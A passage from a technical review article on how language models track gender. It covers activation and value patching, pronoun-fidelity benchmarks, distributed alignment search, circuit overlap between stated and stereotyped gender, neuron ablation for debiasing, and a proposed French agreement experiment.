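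A cue can change the vector at the target without changing the prediction, so the researchers also used value patching. For each text, they wrote a second version with every cue switched to the opposite gender ("Ron" became "Amy", and "actor" became "actress"). They then patched values from the switched text into the original, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

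Patching only the values is especially useful when several words reveal gender. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if a patch changed the key at "Ron" and drew more attention to it, every other word would receive less. The measured effect of "Ron" would then include the loss of gender information from "actor" and "he". Value patching prevents this in the patched layer.

Value patching gave the same ranking as value zeroing. The first cue mattered most for fine-tuned BERT, and later cues mattered most for fine-tuned GPT-2, except in texts with only two cues, where the first mattered more. The second cue in those texts is the last name, which says little about gender, so GPT-2 may rely on the last informative cue. Amirzadeh and colleagues show the effect sizes in graphs for each layer rather than giving numbers, and they draw conclusions about which cue ranks highest.

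### The last cue may hold gender from earlier ones

The switched text changes all the cues at once, which complicates the result for GPT-2. Suppose a biography begins with "Mary" and later contains "She". In the one-dimensional model used earlier, with feminine positive, "She" contributes +1 to the gender coordinate at its own position, and an earlier head has copied another +1.5 there from "Mary". The total is +2.5. In the switched text it is −2.5. If a head at the target gives "She" a weight of 0.5 and copies gender at full strength, patching its value changes what the head writes by

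$$0.5 \times (-2.5 - 2.5) = -2.5$$

If the researchers had switched only "She", its position would have held −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and the patch would have changed the output by $0.5 \times (0.5 - 2.5) = -1$. In this example, 60% of the apparent effect of "She" comes from "Mary".

GPT-2 therefore favors the gender stored at the last cue's position, and some of that information may have come from earlier words, much as the vector at "is" holds the gender of "Sarah". BERT's vectors can collect gender from words on either side, so the vector at the first name can include gender from later words. The values depend on the word alone only in the first layer. Switching one cue at a time would separate a word's own contribution from what its position has collected from other words.

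Redundancy is another difficulty, as it was with "la" and "robe". With six cues, patching one leaves five that still indicate the right pronoun. Restoring a single cue in a run on the switched text would show how much that cue alone affects the model's pronoun prediction.

### When the cues belong to different people

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model keeps track of whose pronoun is whose, a task called pronoun fidelity. Biographies cannot test this, because repeating any pronoun in the text gives the right answer. In the task, one sentence introduces, for example, an accountant with the pronoun "her". Up to five more sentences use "their" for a taxpayer. The last sentence returns to the accountant and leaves a gap for the pronoun. Two people tried a sample, and each got 99.8% right.

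The researchers tested 37 models, from 11 million to 70 billion parameters. A single sentence about the other person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Decoders such as Llama-2 got worse with each further sentence, whereas encoders did worst with one sentence and partly recovered with more. With five such sentences, Llama-2-70B had an accuracy of 0.37, while MosaicBERT, an encoder with 137 million parameters, had 0.87. In most of the errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun.

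This contrast resembles the one Amirzadeh and colleagues found and may have the same cause. The correct pronoun comes first in every text, so, as Gautam and colleagues point out, a model that always repeated the first pronoun would solve the task without connecting that pronoun to the accountant. BERT's reliance on the first cue would therefore look like fidelity here, and GPT-2's reliance on the last like confusion. Putting the accountant's introduction after the sentences about the taxpayer would test this explanation.

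In the German "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass" ("The vet said that"), both the article and the noun mark the vet as a woman, right before the gap where the pronoun goes. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) found in *GRUFF* that seven models almost always choose correctly between "er" ("he") and "sie" ("she") when they see only this sentence. Accuracy falls sharply when an earlier sentence refers to another person with a different pronoun. Between 57% and 95% of the errors repeat that pronoun, depending on the model and the number of such sentences. The wrong pronoun is further from the gap than "Die Tierärztin" is, so the nearest gender cue doesn't always determine the model's choice. An earlier pronoun may have an advantage because the model can copy it directly, whereas a noun supplies only the gender. This is a guess, since Mewes and colleagues measured only the models' choices.

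### Three hypotheses about a technician

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined the inside of models as they performed the English task. In one of their texts, a technician is "they" and a customer, mentioned next, is "she". The model must complete "The technician said that", and the correct pronoun is "they". The researchers tested three hypotheses about how a model chooses:

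- Under entity binding, it stores the technician and "they" as a pair and retrieves the pair when the technician reappears. It answers "they".
- Under recency, it repeats the last pronoun in the story. It answers "she".
- Under stereotype, it uses the pronoun that it associates with technicians and ignores the story. It answers "he".

In a decoder, a position receives no information from later positions. "Technician" comes before "they" in the first sentence, so the vector at that "technician" can't contain information from the pronoun. The pair can exist only at "they" or later, for instance at the second "technician", where a head could have combined the two.

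Here, the stereotype for an occupation is the pronoun a model chooses when given no story. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse. OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for most of them, including engineer. These choices are closer to default pronouns than to social stereotypes.

The study covers ten instruction-tuned decoders from four families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt presents the story, asks which pronoun fills the gap and lists "he", "she" and "they" in random order. The list repeats the pronouns after the story, so an attention head could copy the answer from it.

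### Swapping part of a vector

Activation patching usually replaces a whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces only part of it, and training determines which part. The researcher runs the model on a base text and a source text, then moves the base vector towards the source vector along a few chosen directions, leaving everything perpendicular to them alone. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the new vector is

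$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})\,Q\,Q^\top$$

In a two-dimensional example, the pronoun lies along the diagonal (1, 1), the base vector is (3, 1), and the source vector is (−2, 0). Subtracting the base from the source gives (−5, −1), whose projection onto the diagonal is (−3, −3). Adding this projection to the base gives the new vector, (0, −2). The sum of its coordinates, which carries the pronoun, is −2, as in the source. The first coordinate minus the second is still 2, as in the base. Swapping only one coordinate would have changed this difference and would not have given the source's sum.

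Training adjusts the subspace until the model's answer after the swap matches a hypothesis's prediction. Trinley and colleagues used a variant, boundless DAS, that also learns how many directions to swap. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted pronoun. Guessing among three pronouns would give an accuracy of about one third.

The experiment used three sets of 14,400 text pairs to tell the hypotheses apart. In one set, the base text is the story above, and the source text has no customer and refers to the technician as "she". The binding and recency hypotheses both predict that the swap will change the answer to "she", while the stereotype hypothesis predicts "he". The table gives accuracy on the original task, with and without the second person, and the best swap accuracy from the first search through the layers.

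| Model | Correct, one person | Correct, two people | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

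For every model, the search found a subspace for each hypothesis. To check whether these subspaces were different, the researchers froze each one and tested it on all three sets of pairs. The recency subspace was the most distinct. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.99 on the set designed to isolate recency, 0.12 on the one for binding and 0.00 on the one for stereotype. The scores of the binding and stereotype subspaces usually rose and fell together. Trinley and colleagues describe these two subspaces as overlapping but still conclude that there are "three separable causal subspaces", when the results support two at most.

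It is unclear from the study where in the network these subspaces are, because the best layers reported in its text and tables differ. For OLMo-2-7B, the layer given for binding is 8 in the text and one table, but 14 in two other tables.

### Does a learned subspace show a mechanism the model uses?

A successful swap proves that changing the subspace can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses the subspace to choose a pronoun. This problem is greater for DAS than for ordinary patching, because DAS training searches for whatever swap will produce the desired answer. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. Trinley and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs for evaluation, which guards against memorising individual texts, but those pairs use the same templates and occupations as the training pairs.

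One danger is the illusion described earlier, in which a patch copies a signal from a part of the vector that the output ignores into a part that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can happen in a subspace of any size if it combines the ignored and inactive directions with others that barely vary with the feature. Boundless DAS can choose such a subspace.

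A second danger, which can arise even without an inactive direction, is that the vector may already contain the answer the model has chosen. In a source text with only the technician, who is "she", that answer will usually be "she". Swapping the direction that encodes this answer would then turn "they" into "she", as both binding and recency predict, even if the model had reached its answer in some other way. The researchers would have mistaken the mechanism's result for the mechanism itself. For OLMo-2-1B, a swap that always pushed towards "he" would likewise satisfy the stereotype hypothesis for every occupation.

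Removing a subspace would better test whether the model uses it. If the recency subspace causes the wrong answers about the technician, erasing it from ordinary runs should make the model repeat the customer's pronoun less often, while leaving its other answers mostly unchanged.

### What does 91 to 99.5% measure?

Since no hypothesis explained everything, Trinley and colleagues combined the three. If binding predicts the pronoun $g$, recency predicts $r$ and stereotype predicts $s$, the score for an answer $a$ is

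$$\text{logit}(a) = w_G\,[a = g] + w_R(r)\,[a = r] + w_S(s)\,[a = s]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Take weights of 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 1.5 for stereotype. In the story about the technician, "they" gets a logit of 1, "she" 2 and "he" 1.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 19%, 51% and 31%, so the mixture favours the customer's pronoun.

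The researchers fitted the weights for all ten models and reported that the mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5% of behaviour. This percentage measures how similar the mixture's probability distribution is to the model's, calculated as 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, rather than how often the mixture predicts the model's answer correctly. Even quite different distributions score high on this measure. If the model gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the mixture predicts 30%, 50% and 20%, their similarity is 0.96 even though the most likely pronoun is different.

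Simpler mixtures score nearly as well as all three hypotheses together. For Llama-3.1-8B, recency alone reaches 0.966, compared with 0.970 for all three. For OLMo-2-1B, stereotype alone reaches 0.991, compared with 0.995. The lowest score overall is 0.700, for binding alone in Qwen2.5-7B. A baseline that always predicts the same three probabilities would make these scores easier to judge.

The mixture's high scores also can't confirm that DAS found the right directions, because the researchers got the distributions for the fit by replacing the entire residual stream vector at the chosen layer, with no learned rotation.

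Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal and that binding contributes little. But the comparison is uneven, because recency and stereotype each have three weights, one for every pronoun, while binding has only one. The extra weights can absorb a general preference for one pronoun, and some models have a strong one. When the story mentioned a second person, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.0% of the time if the correct pronoun was "they", but only 33.3% of the time for "he" and 24.4% for "she". Stereotype doesn't easily explain this, since the same model chose "he" for most occupations when there was no story. The model may favour "they" in this kind of multiple-choice question, which would be a fourth influence.

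Binding may also matter more in the larger models than the mixture suggests. Leaving binding out of the mixture for Qwen2.5-72B lowers the similarity only from 0.964 to 0.962. But the model answered correctly 82.0% of the time with two people in the story, so something in it must distinguish the technician's pronoun from the customer's, or at least the first pronoun from the last.

### Two routes for copying

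The final part of the study looks for the attention heads that bring the pronoun to the answer. It borrows an idea from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which found two kinds of copying heads in models of about 7 billion parameters. Token-level heads attend to the next token to be copied and repeat it. Concept-level heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and copy the whole word. The researchers identified concept-level heads by measuring how much a head's output at the position just before a word such as "waxwing" raised the probability of the word's second token.

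Removing the concept-level heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. Feucht and colleagues compare this with a form of dyslexia in which a person reads "canary" as "parrot".

Trinley and colleagues apply this distinction to pronouns. They propose that a concept-level route retrieves the technician and the pronoun as a unit, while a token-level route repeats the surface form of the most recent pronoun. Binding and stereotype would both use the concept-level route because both connect a pronoun with an occupation, which would explain why their subspaces overlap. Recency would use the token-level route.

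To find the heads, the researchers paired texts that had the technician's and the customer's sentences in opposite orders. They patched each head's output at the final position from one text into the other. They then set the highest-ranked heads to zero and measured accuracy on 50 new examples. The table shows accuracy before and after, with the change from removing the same number of random heads in brackets.

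| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 to 0.96 (−0.04) | 21 | 0.48 to 0.76 (−0.04) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 to 0.16 (−0.07) | 72 | 0.80 to 0.44 (−0.22) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 to 0.16 (0.00) | 41 | 0.34 to 0.08 (−0.01) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 to 0.70 (0.00) | 61 | 0.68 to 0.64 (0.00) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 to 0.86 (−0.02) | 49 | 0.80 to 0.64 (−0.03) |
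| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 to 0.30 (−0.07) | 1 | 0.46 to 0.90 (−0.05) |

The results for the concept-level heads are the strongest in the study. In three of the six models, removing between 11 and 29 heads eliminated most of the correct answers, while removing random heads did almost nothing. In the example prompt for this test, the technician's pronoun comes before the customer's, so these heads must help the model choose the earlier pronoun over the later one. Heads that simply favour the first pronoun would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that these heads connect the pronoun with the technician.

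The way the researchers selected the heads adds to this doubt. If a head retrieved the technician's pronoun regardless of sentence order, it would write nearly the same thing in both versions of a text, so patching one version into the other would change little. The test therefore favours heads that promote the technician's pronoun more strongly when it comes first.

The evidence for the token-level route is weaker. Trinley and colleagues describe it as spread over many heads with small effects, because they found no distinct group of high-scoring heads. In OLMo-2-1B, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after they removed 72 heads. But removing 72 random heads lowered accuracy by 0.22, so only 0.14 of the 0.36 drop is specific to the chosen heads. In OLMo-2-13B, removing 61 heads barely changed accuracy.

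Removing token-level heads raised accuracy in two models. The paper reports gains of 0.44 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the accuracies it lists for Llama differ by only 0.28, or 14 of the 50 examples. The gain in Qwen came from removing a single head, which doesn't fit a route made of many weak heads.

These gains show that some heads suppress the answer that the test counts as correct, but not that those heads copy the most recent pronoun. The researchers take the gains as evidence that the two routes compete, arguing that the model can give the correct pronoun once it stops repeating the most recent one. That argument requires the most recent pronoun to be wrong. In their example prompt for the token-level test, however, the technician's sentence comes second, so the most recent pronoun is correct, and a model that stopped repeating it should do no better. If "accuracy"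 in this test instead means giving the customer's pronoun, which the paper assigns to these prompts, a gain would mean more wrong answers.

A simpler explanation of the two kinds of heads could be that both copy a pronoun in the same way, through similar value and output matrices, and differ only in where they attend. A head that finds the technician's sentence and copies "he" from it would look like a concept-level head, even though it copies only a surface form. Patching a head's whole output can't distinguish this from retrieving a bound pair. Patching the values at "he" separately from the keys could, because it would show whether the head copies the pronoun from there or an already combined pair from a later position.

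## Does stereotyped gender take the same route as stated gender?

A model can continue both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", although only "sister" specifies a gender. If the model uses the same heads and directions for both words, an intervention that removes its bias toward "she" for nurses may also make it less likely to use "she" for sisters, where the pronoun is correct.

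Stereotyped gender could be a weaker version of the signal for stated gender. In the one-dimensional model used earlier, "sister" might have a gender coordinate of +2 and "nurse" one of +0.8. Every later component would then process both signals in the same way, and weakening any of these components would shrink both effects by the same proportion. Alternatively, the gender of "nurse" could travel through separate heads or along a separate direction, and join the route of stated gender only near the output, where something has to raise the logit of "she" in either case.

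### Early searches in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues pioneered the search for the components behind gender bias in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). Causal mediation analysis, as they used it, is a form of activation patching. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), using 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that". They replaced each attention head's output, one at a time, with its output on a sentence that states the opposite gender, here "The man said that", and measured the relative change in the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". If "he" goes from a quarter as probable as "she" to three quarters as probable, the ratio has tripled, which counts as an effect of 2.

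They compared this method with ACDC and with their own method, which trains a mask over the heads. The mask sets how much of each head's output comes from the other sentence. They trained it to change the pronoun as much as possible using only a few heads, while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods.

Most of the heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the test sentences, because the earlier attention experiments mainly tested which of two people a pronoun refers to. Chintam and colleagues' method also favours late layers, because they changed activations only at the last position. They could therefore find a head that brings gender to that position, but not one that first copies it from "nurse" to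 "said".

Heads 9.7 and 10.9, the last two heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names, are also in the last four layers. But those layers contain 46 other heads, so this overlap is poor evidence that names and occupations share a route.

### From a name to an occupation

Dunefsky and Cohan compared directions rather than heads. Besides pronoun prediction, they studied which occupation GPT-Neo-1.3B predicts after prompts such as "My friend Sarah is an excellent". Their observable is the sum of the logits for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus the sum for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor".

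One group of paths starts at the name and runs through heads 6.6 and 9.1. These paths' feature vector for occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the vector for "she" minus "he", or 0.977 with MLP 1 added at the start of the path. On 600 prompts, the dot product of the occupation vector with the vector at the name explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference for the stereotypically female occupations.

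In ordinary text, the tokens with the highest dot products were mostly women's names and endings such as the "ine" of "Josephine". The lowest were mostly nouns such as "husband" and "brother", along with "his" and "male". The direction therefore covers words that state gender as well as names. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to predict pronouns and occupations. They warn that low-compute attempts to remove bias while a model is running will probably also make it worse at choosing correct pronouns.

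But in their experiment, the gender comes from a name and the stereotype is in the answer, which is the reverse of the nurse prompt. This is good evidence that stated gender drives stereotyped predictions, but it doesn't establish that the vector at "nurse" has a feminine component along the same direction. None of the example tokens they list is an occupation. Comparing the dot products of "nurse" and "electrician" with that direction would be an easy check.

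As with subject and object pronouns, the similarity may also be high partly because both feature vectors pass through heads 6.6 and 9.1. The researchers chose the paths for occupations using only one pair of prompts.

### Circuits for "sister" and "nurse"

Veloso and Schütze compared stated and stereotyped cues directly. Their benchmark, GKnow, crosses five kinds of cue with the same five kinds of answer:

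- pronouns
- the explicit gender words "man", "woman", "male" and "female"
- names
- nouns with lexical gender, such as "sister"
- stereotypes, made up of 40 occupations and 62 adjectives such as "nurturing" and "ambitious"

Excluding the five combinations that pair a kind with itself leaves 20 subsets. The experiments used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. The circuit comparison covers only the eight subsets whose answer is a pronoun or an explicit gender word, because in the other subsets the models assigned the expected answers probabilities well below 1%.

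For each subset, the researchers ranked the connections with EAP-IG and added them in steps of 10,000, less than 1% of a model's total, until the circuit reached the required 80% of the model's behaviour. They measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The table gives their results for pronouns, with "sister" standing for all nouns with lexical gender and "nurse" for all stereotypes.

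| | Llama-3.1-8b | Olmo-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in heads and MLPs | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Overlap in connections | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| "Sister" prompts, "sister" circuit | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| "Sister" prompts, "nurse" circuit | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| "Nurse" prompts, "nurse" circuit | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| "Nurse" prompts, "sister" circuit | 0.75 | 0.91 |

If the two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.46 means that each shares about 63% of its connections with the other. This is far above chance, since two random circuits, each with 5% of a model's connections, would have an overlap of less than 0.03. The overlap in heads and MLPs is less informative, because a circuit with tens of thousands of connections can easily include a large share of the model's thousand or so components.

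Some evidence from Llama suggests that stereotypes have their own connections. Its "sister" circuit overlaps more with the circuits for explicit gender words (0.67) and names (0.57) than with the stereotype circuit. In Olmo, the corresponding overlaps are 0.46 and 0.39, so the stereotype circuit doesn't stand out.

The last four rows show each circuit's faithfulness on its own prompts and on the other kind. The "nurse" circuit handles "sister" prompts as well as the "sister" circuit does. The "sister" circuit transfers less well to "nurse" prompts, especially in Llama. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled" at the circuit level, which fits the overlap Trinley and colleagues found between their binding and stereotype subspaces.

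The most striking transfer was in Llama, where the circuit for stating the gender of someone like a nurse scored 1.00 on pronoun prompts such as "She identifies as", meaning it completely recovered the model's behaviour. The circuit found on those pronoun prompts scored only 0.91 on them. Veloso and Schütze note that this can happen because faithfulness measures only whether a circuit produces the expected behaviour. The search also stops soon after a circuit passes 80%, so a larger circuit from another task can easily score higher. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't prove that the two mechanisms match perfectly.

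The averages of 77.2% and 72.9% given earlier for Llama's gender-stating circuits don't show whether stereotyped gender takes the same route as stated gender, because Veloso and Schütze mixed the two kinds of cue in both. Pronoun circuits transfer much less well. Their individual scores in the published matrix average about 46% on prompts that ask for a gender.

"Nurse" is also a stronger stereotype than most in the benchmark, whose feminine adjectives include "polite", "honest" and "loyal". Llama gave "she" an average probability of 15% after feminine stereotypes, compared with 55% after feminine nouns such as "sister". The gap was smaller for "he", which averaged 55% after masculine stereotypes and 66% after masculine nouns. Llama may therefore show little stereotyping on many of the feminine prompts, which would leave little for a circuit to explain.

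Some prompts may test knowledge of group statistics rather than bias. One template contains a question about what gender a group usually is, followed by "They are typically". For nurses, "female" is a correct answer about the workforce, and a model can give that answer without predicting that any particular nurse is a woman.

### Why shared connections may carry different signals

Part of the overlap may come from the corrupted prompts. Whether the original prompt has a stated gender ("sister") or a stereotyped one ("nurse"), the corrupted version normally replaces a feminine subject with "male" and a masculine one with "woman". Replacing "nurse" with "male" removes a stereotype but also introduces a stated gender.

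Suppose that stated and stereotyped gender have completely separate routes, with signals $F$ and $S$, and that the logit difference between "she" and "he" is $2F + S$. For "nurse", $F = 0$ and $S = 1$, so the logit difference is +1. For "male", $F = -1$ and $S = 0$, which gives −2. Of the 3 points between the two prompts, 2 come from the stated route. A circuit with only that route would give a logit difference of 0 on the nurse prompt and recover

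$$\frac{0-(-2)}{1-(-2)} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of the gap, even though the stated route contributes nothing to "she" when the model reads "nurse" in an ordinary run.

This invented model also reproduces the asymmetry in the table. A search on the nurse prompts would find both routes, so the resulting circuit would work on "sister" as well. A search on the sister prompts would find only the stated route, so its circuit would do worse on "nurse". The same asymmetry could arise if stereotypes used the stated route plus extra steps, or if the stereotype circuits were larger. Replacing "nurse" with "electrician" would be a better comparison, because neither word states a gender, so only the stereotype changes. Chintam and colleagues also used "man" and "woman" in their corrupted prompts, so the same doubt applies to the attention heads they identified.

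Even with better prompts, two signals can use the same connection at different positions. A head could copy the gender of "sister" to "is" and the gender of "nurse" to "nice", and the same later head could read it from either position. Veloso and Schütze's circuits don't include position, so they would be identical even though the signals take different routes through the sentence.

Direction is the more important gap for anyone who wants to remove bias, because the circuits can look the same whether or not the stated and stereotyped signals point the same way. A connection in Llama carries a vector of 4,096 numbers, which has room for many signals. In a two-dimensional example, "sister" might send (1, 0) through a connection and "nurse" might send (0, 0.4). Cutting the connection would disrupt both signals, but erasing only the second coordinate would remove the stereotype and leave the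 signal from "sister" unchanged. If "nurse" instead sends (0.4, 0), the stereotype can't be erased selectively at that connection.

### Removing neurons that support stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze also looked at MLP neurons, the pattern detectors in the feed-forward layers. They used a gradient method to rank the neurons by how much they contributed to answers such as "female" for the gender of a nurturing person. They then set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero and tested the models on new prompts.

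With 50 neurons removed, Llama preferred the stereotyped answer on 52.5% of stereotype prompts, down from 78.75%. Neutral answers such as "they" rose from 0% to 30%. On prompts that state the gender, however, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 89.6%. A test that contained only stereotype prompts would miss this drop and count the removal as a success. Removing random neurons had almost no effect on either kind of prompt.

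For a closer comparison, this table shows the gap in probability between the masculine and feminine answers, in percentage points, before and after removing 50 neurons. DiFair is a separate benchmark of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit.

| Prompts | Llama | Reduction | Olmo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotyped | 21.8 to 7.5 | 66% | 17.1 to 11.0 | 36% |
| GKnow, factual | 43.8 to 18.0 | 59% | 40.0 to 23.4 | 42% |
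| DiFair, no gender cue | 6.5 to 2.2 | 66% | 9.6 to 4.8 | 50% |
| DiFair, gender cue | 45.6 to 15.3 | 66% | 48.3 to 26.7 | 45% |

The absolute losses are larger where the text states a gender than where it only suggests one through a stereotype, but the proportional losses are similar within each model. This pattern would appear if stereotypes produced a weaker version of the same signal as stated gender. It would also appear if stated and stereotyped gender took separate routes that met at the removed neurons, in which case the model could still represent the two differently before that point.

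At least some shared neurons are close to the output. In Olmo, one neuron in the last layer is among the most important for predicting pronouns, whether the gender comes from an explicit gender word, a name, a lexical noun or a stereotype. It lowers the logits of "she", "her" and "woman". Such a neuron would affect the pronoun whichever route the gender information took, so we can learn little about that route from the neuron's importance for both "sister" and "nurse".

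The researchers also removed neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped gender. In Llama, this changed the average probability of the expected answer by less than half a percentage point and did not change which answer the model preferred on any prompt. This suggests that few neurons are specific to stereotypes. But the test left out every neuron that also ranked highly for stated gender, and these may include the most influential ones. For pronoun prompts, 70 of the top 100 neurons for stereotypes in Llama are also in the top 100 for lexical nouns, as are 84 in Olmo.

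Some of the damage has nothing to do with gender. After Veloso and Schütze removed five neurons from Olmo, the model became less likely to produce pronouns of any kind. Across the stereotype prompts, the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next tokens fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Whether removing neurons affects factual or stereotyped prompts more also depends on what replaces their activations. With averages instead of zeros, removing 50 neurons from Olmo lowered the probability of the expected answer by 32.5 points on factual prompts and 13.9 on stereotyped ones. In Llama, the drop was larger on stereotyped prompts, at 6.1 points compared with 3.3 on factual ones.

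Fine-tuning heads can do less damage than removing them. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned only the ten heads that their mask method selected, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences, the share of pairs in which GPT-2 small preferred the more stereotyped sentence fell from 58% to 55%. Fine-tuning ten random heads left it at 58%. Accuracy on a test of gender agreement, where a word such as "herself" has to match the person it refers to, stayed at 95%. This suggests that researchers can reduce some bias without harming the model's handling of stated gender, but the three-point reduction is so small that stereotyped and stated gender could share the whole route without a measurable loss of accuracy.

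## What is known about grammatical gender in languages such as French, Spanish and German?

To choose "bleue", a model must have learned that "robe" is feminine and must carry that fact from the noun to the adjective. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced this transfer through a transformer by activation or path patching, in French or any other language with grammatical gender. The best indirect evidence about the route comes from number agreement, where researchers have patched individual attention heads in many languages. The next best is a study of pronouns in several languages, which traces gender between positions but starts from people's names. Studies of German articles and of shared grammatical features concern the gender of nouns but don't trace it through the sentence. Work on recurrent networks is the least informative because those networks have no attention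 heads.

### Why "bleue" is a harder case than "she"

Spanish has pairs of nouns such as "programador" and "programadora", a male and a female programmer, which a researcher can swap without changing the rest of the meaning. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) uses such pairs and excludes nouns for things, because their gender is fixed. "Puente" ("bridge"), for example, is masculine and has no feminine form, so replacing it with a feminine noun requires a different word.

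Replacing the feminine "robe" ("dress") with the masculine "manteau" ("coat") changes the garment as well as the gender, so a patch between the two prompts transfers both differences. Replacing "robe" with "jupe" ("skirt") can serve as a control, because it changes the garment but keeps the feminine gender. A component that responds to the change to "manteau" but hardly at all to the change to "jupe" probably carries gender information. Researchers would need many such sets of nouns, because the result from any one set could depend on other peculiarities of its nouns.

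The word before the noun must not reveal the gender either. "Votre" ("your") goes with both genders, and so does "l'" before a vowel. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (2024), a study of how French-language networks learn the gender of new nouns, uses test sentences like "je vois l'ampoule plus ou moins marron sur laquelle" ("I see the more or less brown bulb on which"). Only "ampoule" shows that "laquelle" must be feminine.

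A second noun makes the test harder. Sukumaran and colleagues used sentences such as "la robe avec le sac est très bleue" ("the dress with the bag is very blue"), where the masculine "sac" is closer to the adjective than "robe" is. Grammar alone determines that the adjective agrees with "robe", so a head that copies gender from the nearest noun would wrongly produce "bleu". The English stories about a technician and a customer also contain two candidate nouns, but the wrong pronoun still makes a grammatical sentence about the other person.

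### What a path-patching experiment would measure

A suitable clean prompt is "Votre robe avec le sac est très", and the corrupted one is "Votre manteau avec le sac est très". "Robe" and "manteau" should have the same number of tokens. The measure is the logit of "bleue" minus the logit of "bleu". If the tokeniser splits "bleue", another adjective can replace it.

Suppose that a head at "très" gives the subject a weight of 0.5 and the second noun a weight of 0.3, whatever their genders. Each feminine noun adds 4 times its weight to the logit difference, and each masculine noun subtracts the same amount. Replacing "le sac" with the feminine "la ceinture" ("the belt") gives four combinations:

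| Subject | Second noun | Logit difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| robe (feminine) | ceinture (feminine) | 2.0 + 1.2 = +3.2 | bleue |
| robe (feminine) | sac (masculine) | 2.0 − 1.2 = +0.8 | bleue |
| manteau (masculine) | ceinture (feminine) | −2.0 + 1.2 = −0.8 | bleu |
| manteau (masculine) | sac (masculine) | −2.0 − 1.2 = −3.2 | bleu |

This model is always right, but its margin shrinks from 3.2 to 0.8 when the genders conflict. If the two weights were the other way round, the logit difference for "robe" with "sac" would be 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and the model would wrongly choose "bleu". A model that had never learned the gender of "robe" could make the same mistake. Accuracy scores can't distinguish a head that looks at the wrong noun from a model that lacks the right information about the noun. Patching can, and a full experiment would have four parts:

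1. Patch the residual stream at each position and layer. If the gender passes through "avec" or "est", there should be layers in which patching "robe" no longer works fully and patching the word in between does.
2. Patch the path from each head at "très" to the output, to find the heads that write the gender signal there.
3. Work backwards into the values of those heads, as Chen and colleagues did for search models, but at one position at a time. They patched all positions together, which would hide a stop at "avec".
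4. Patch the queries and keys of the same heads, to learn how they select "robe" over "sac".

The fourth part needs a different corrupted prompt, because "robe" and "manteau" are both subjects and swapping them may leave the attention weights unchanged. "Votre sac avec la robe est très" reverses the roles of the two nouns, so using it would show which earlier components mark a noun as the subject.

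### Gender from names to pronouns, across languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. The researchers studied four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In their gender task, a model should continue "James lied because" with "he" and "Mary lied because" with "she". The task has equivalents such as "Mario rise perché lui" ("Mario laughed because he") in Italian. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what part of a vector to swap between two prompts, and limited it to a single direction for each layer and each part of the sentence.

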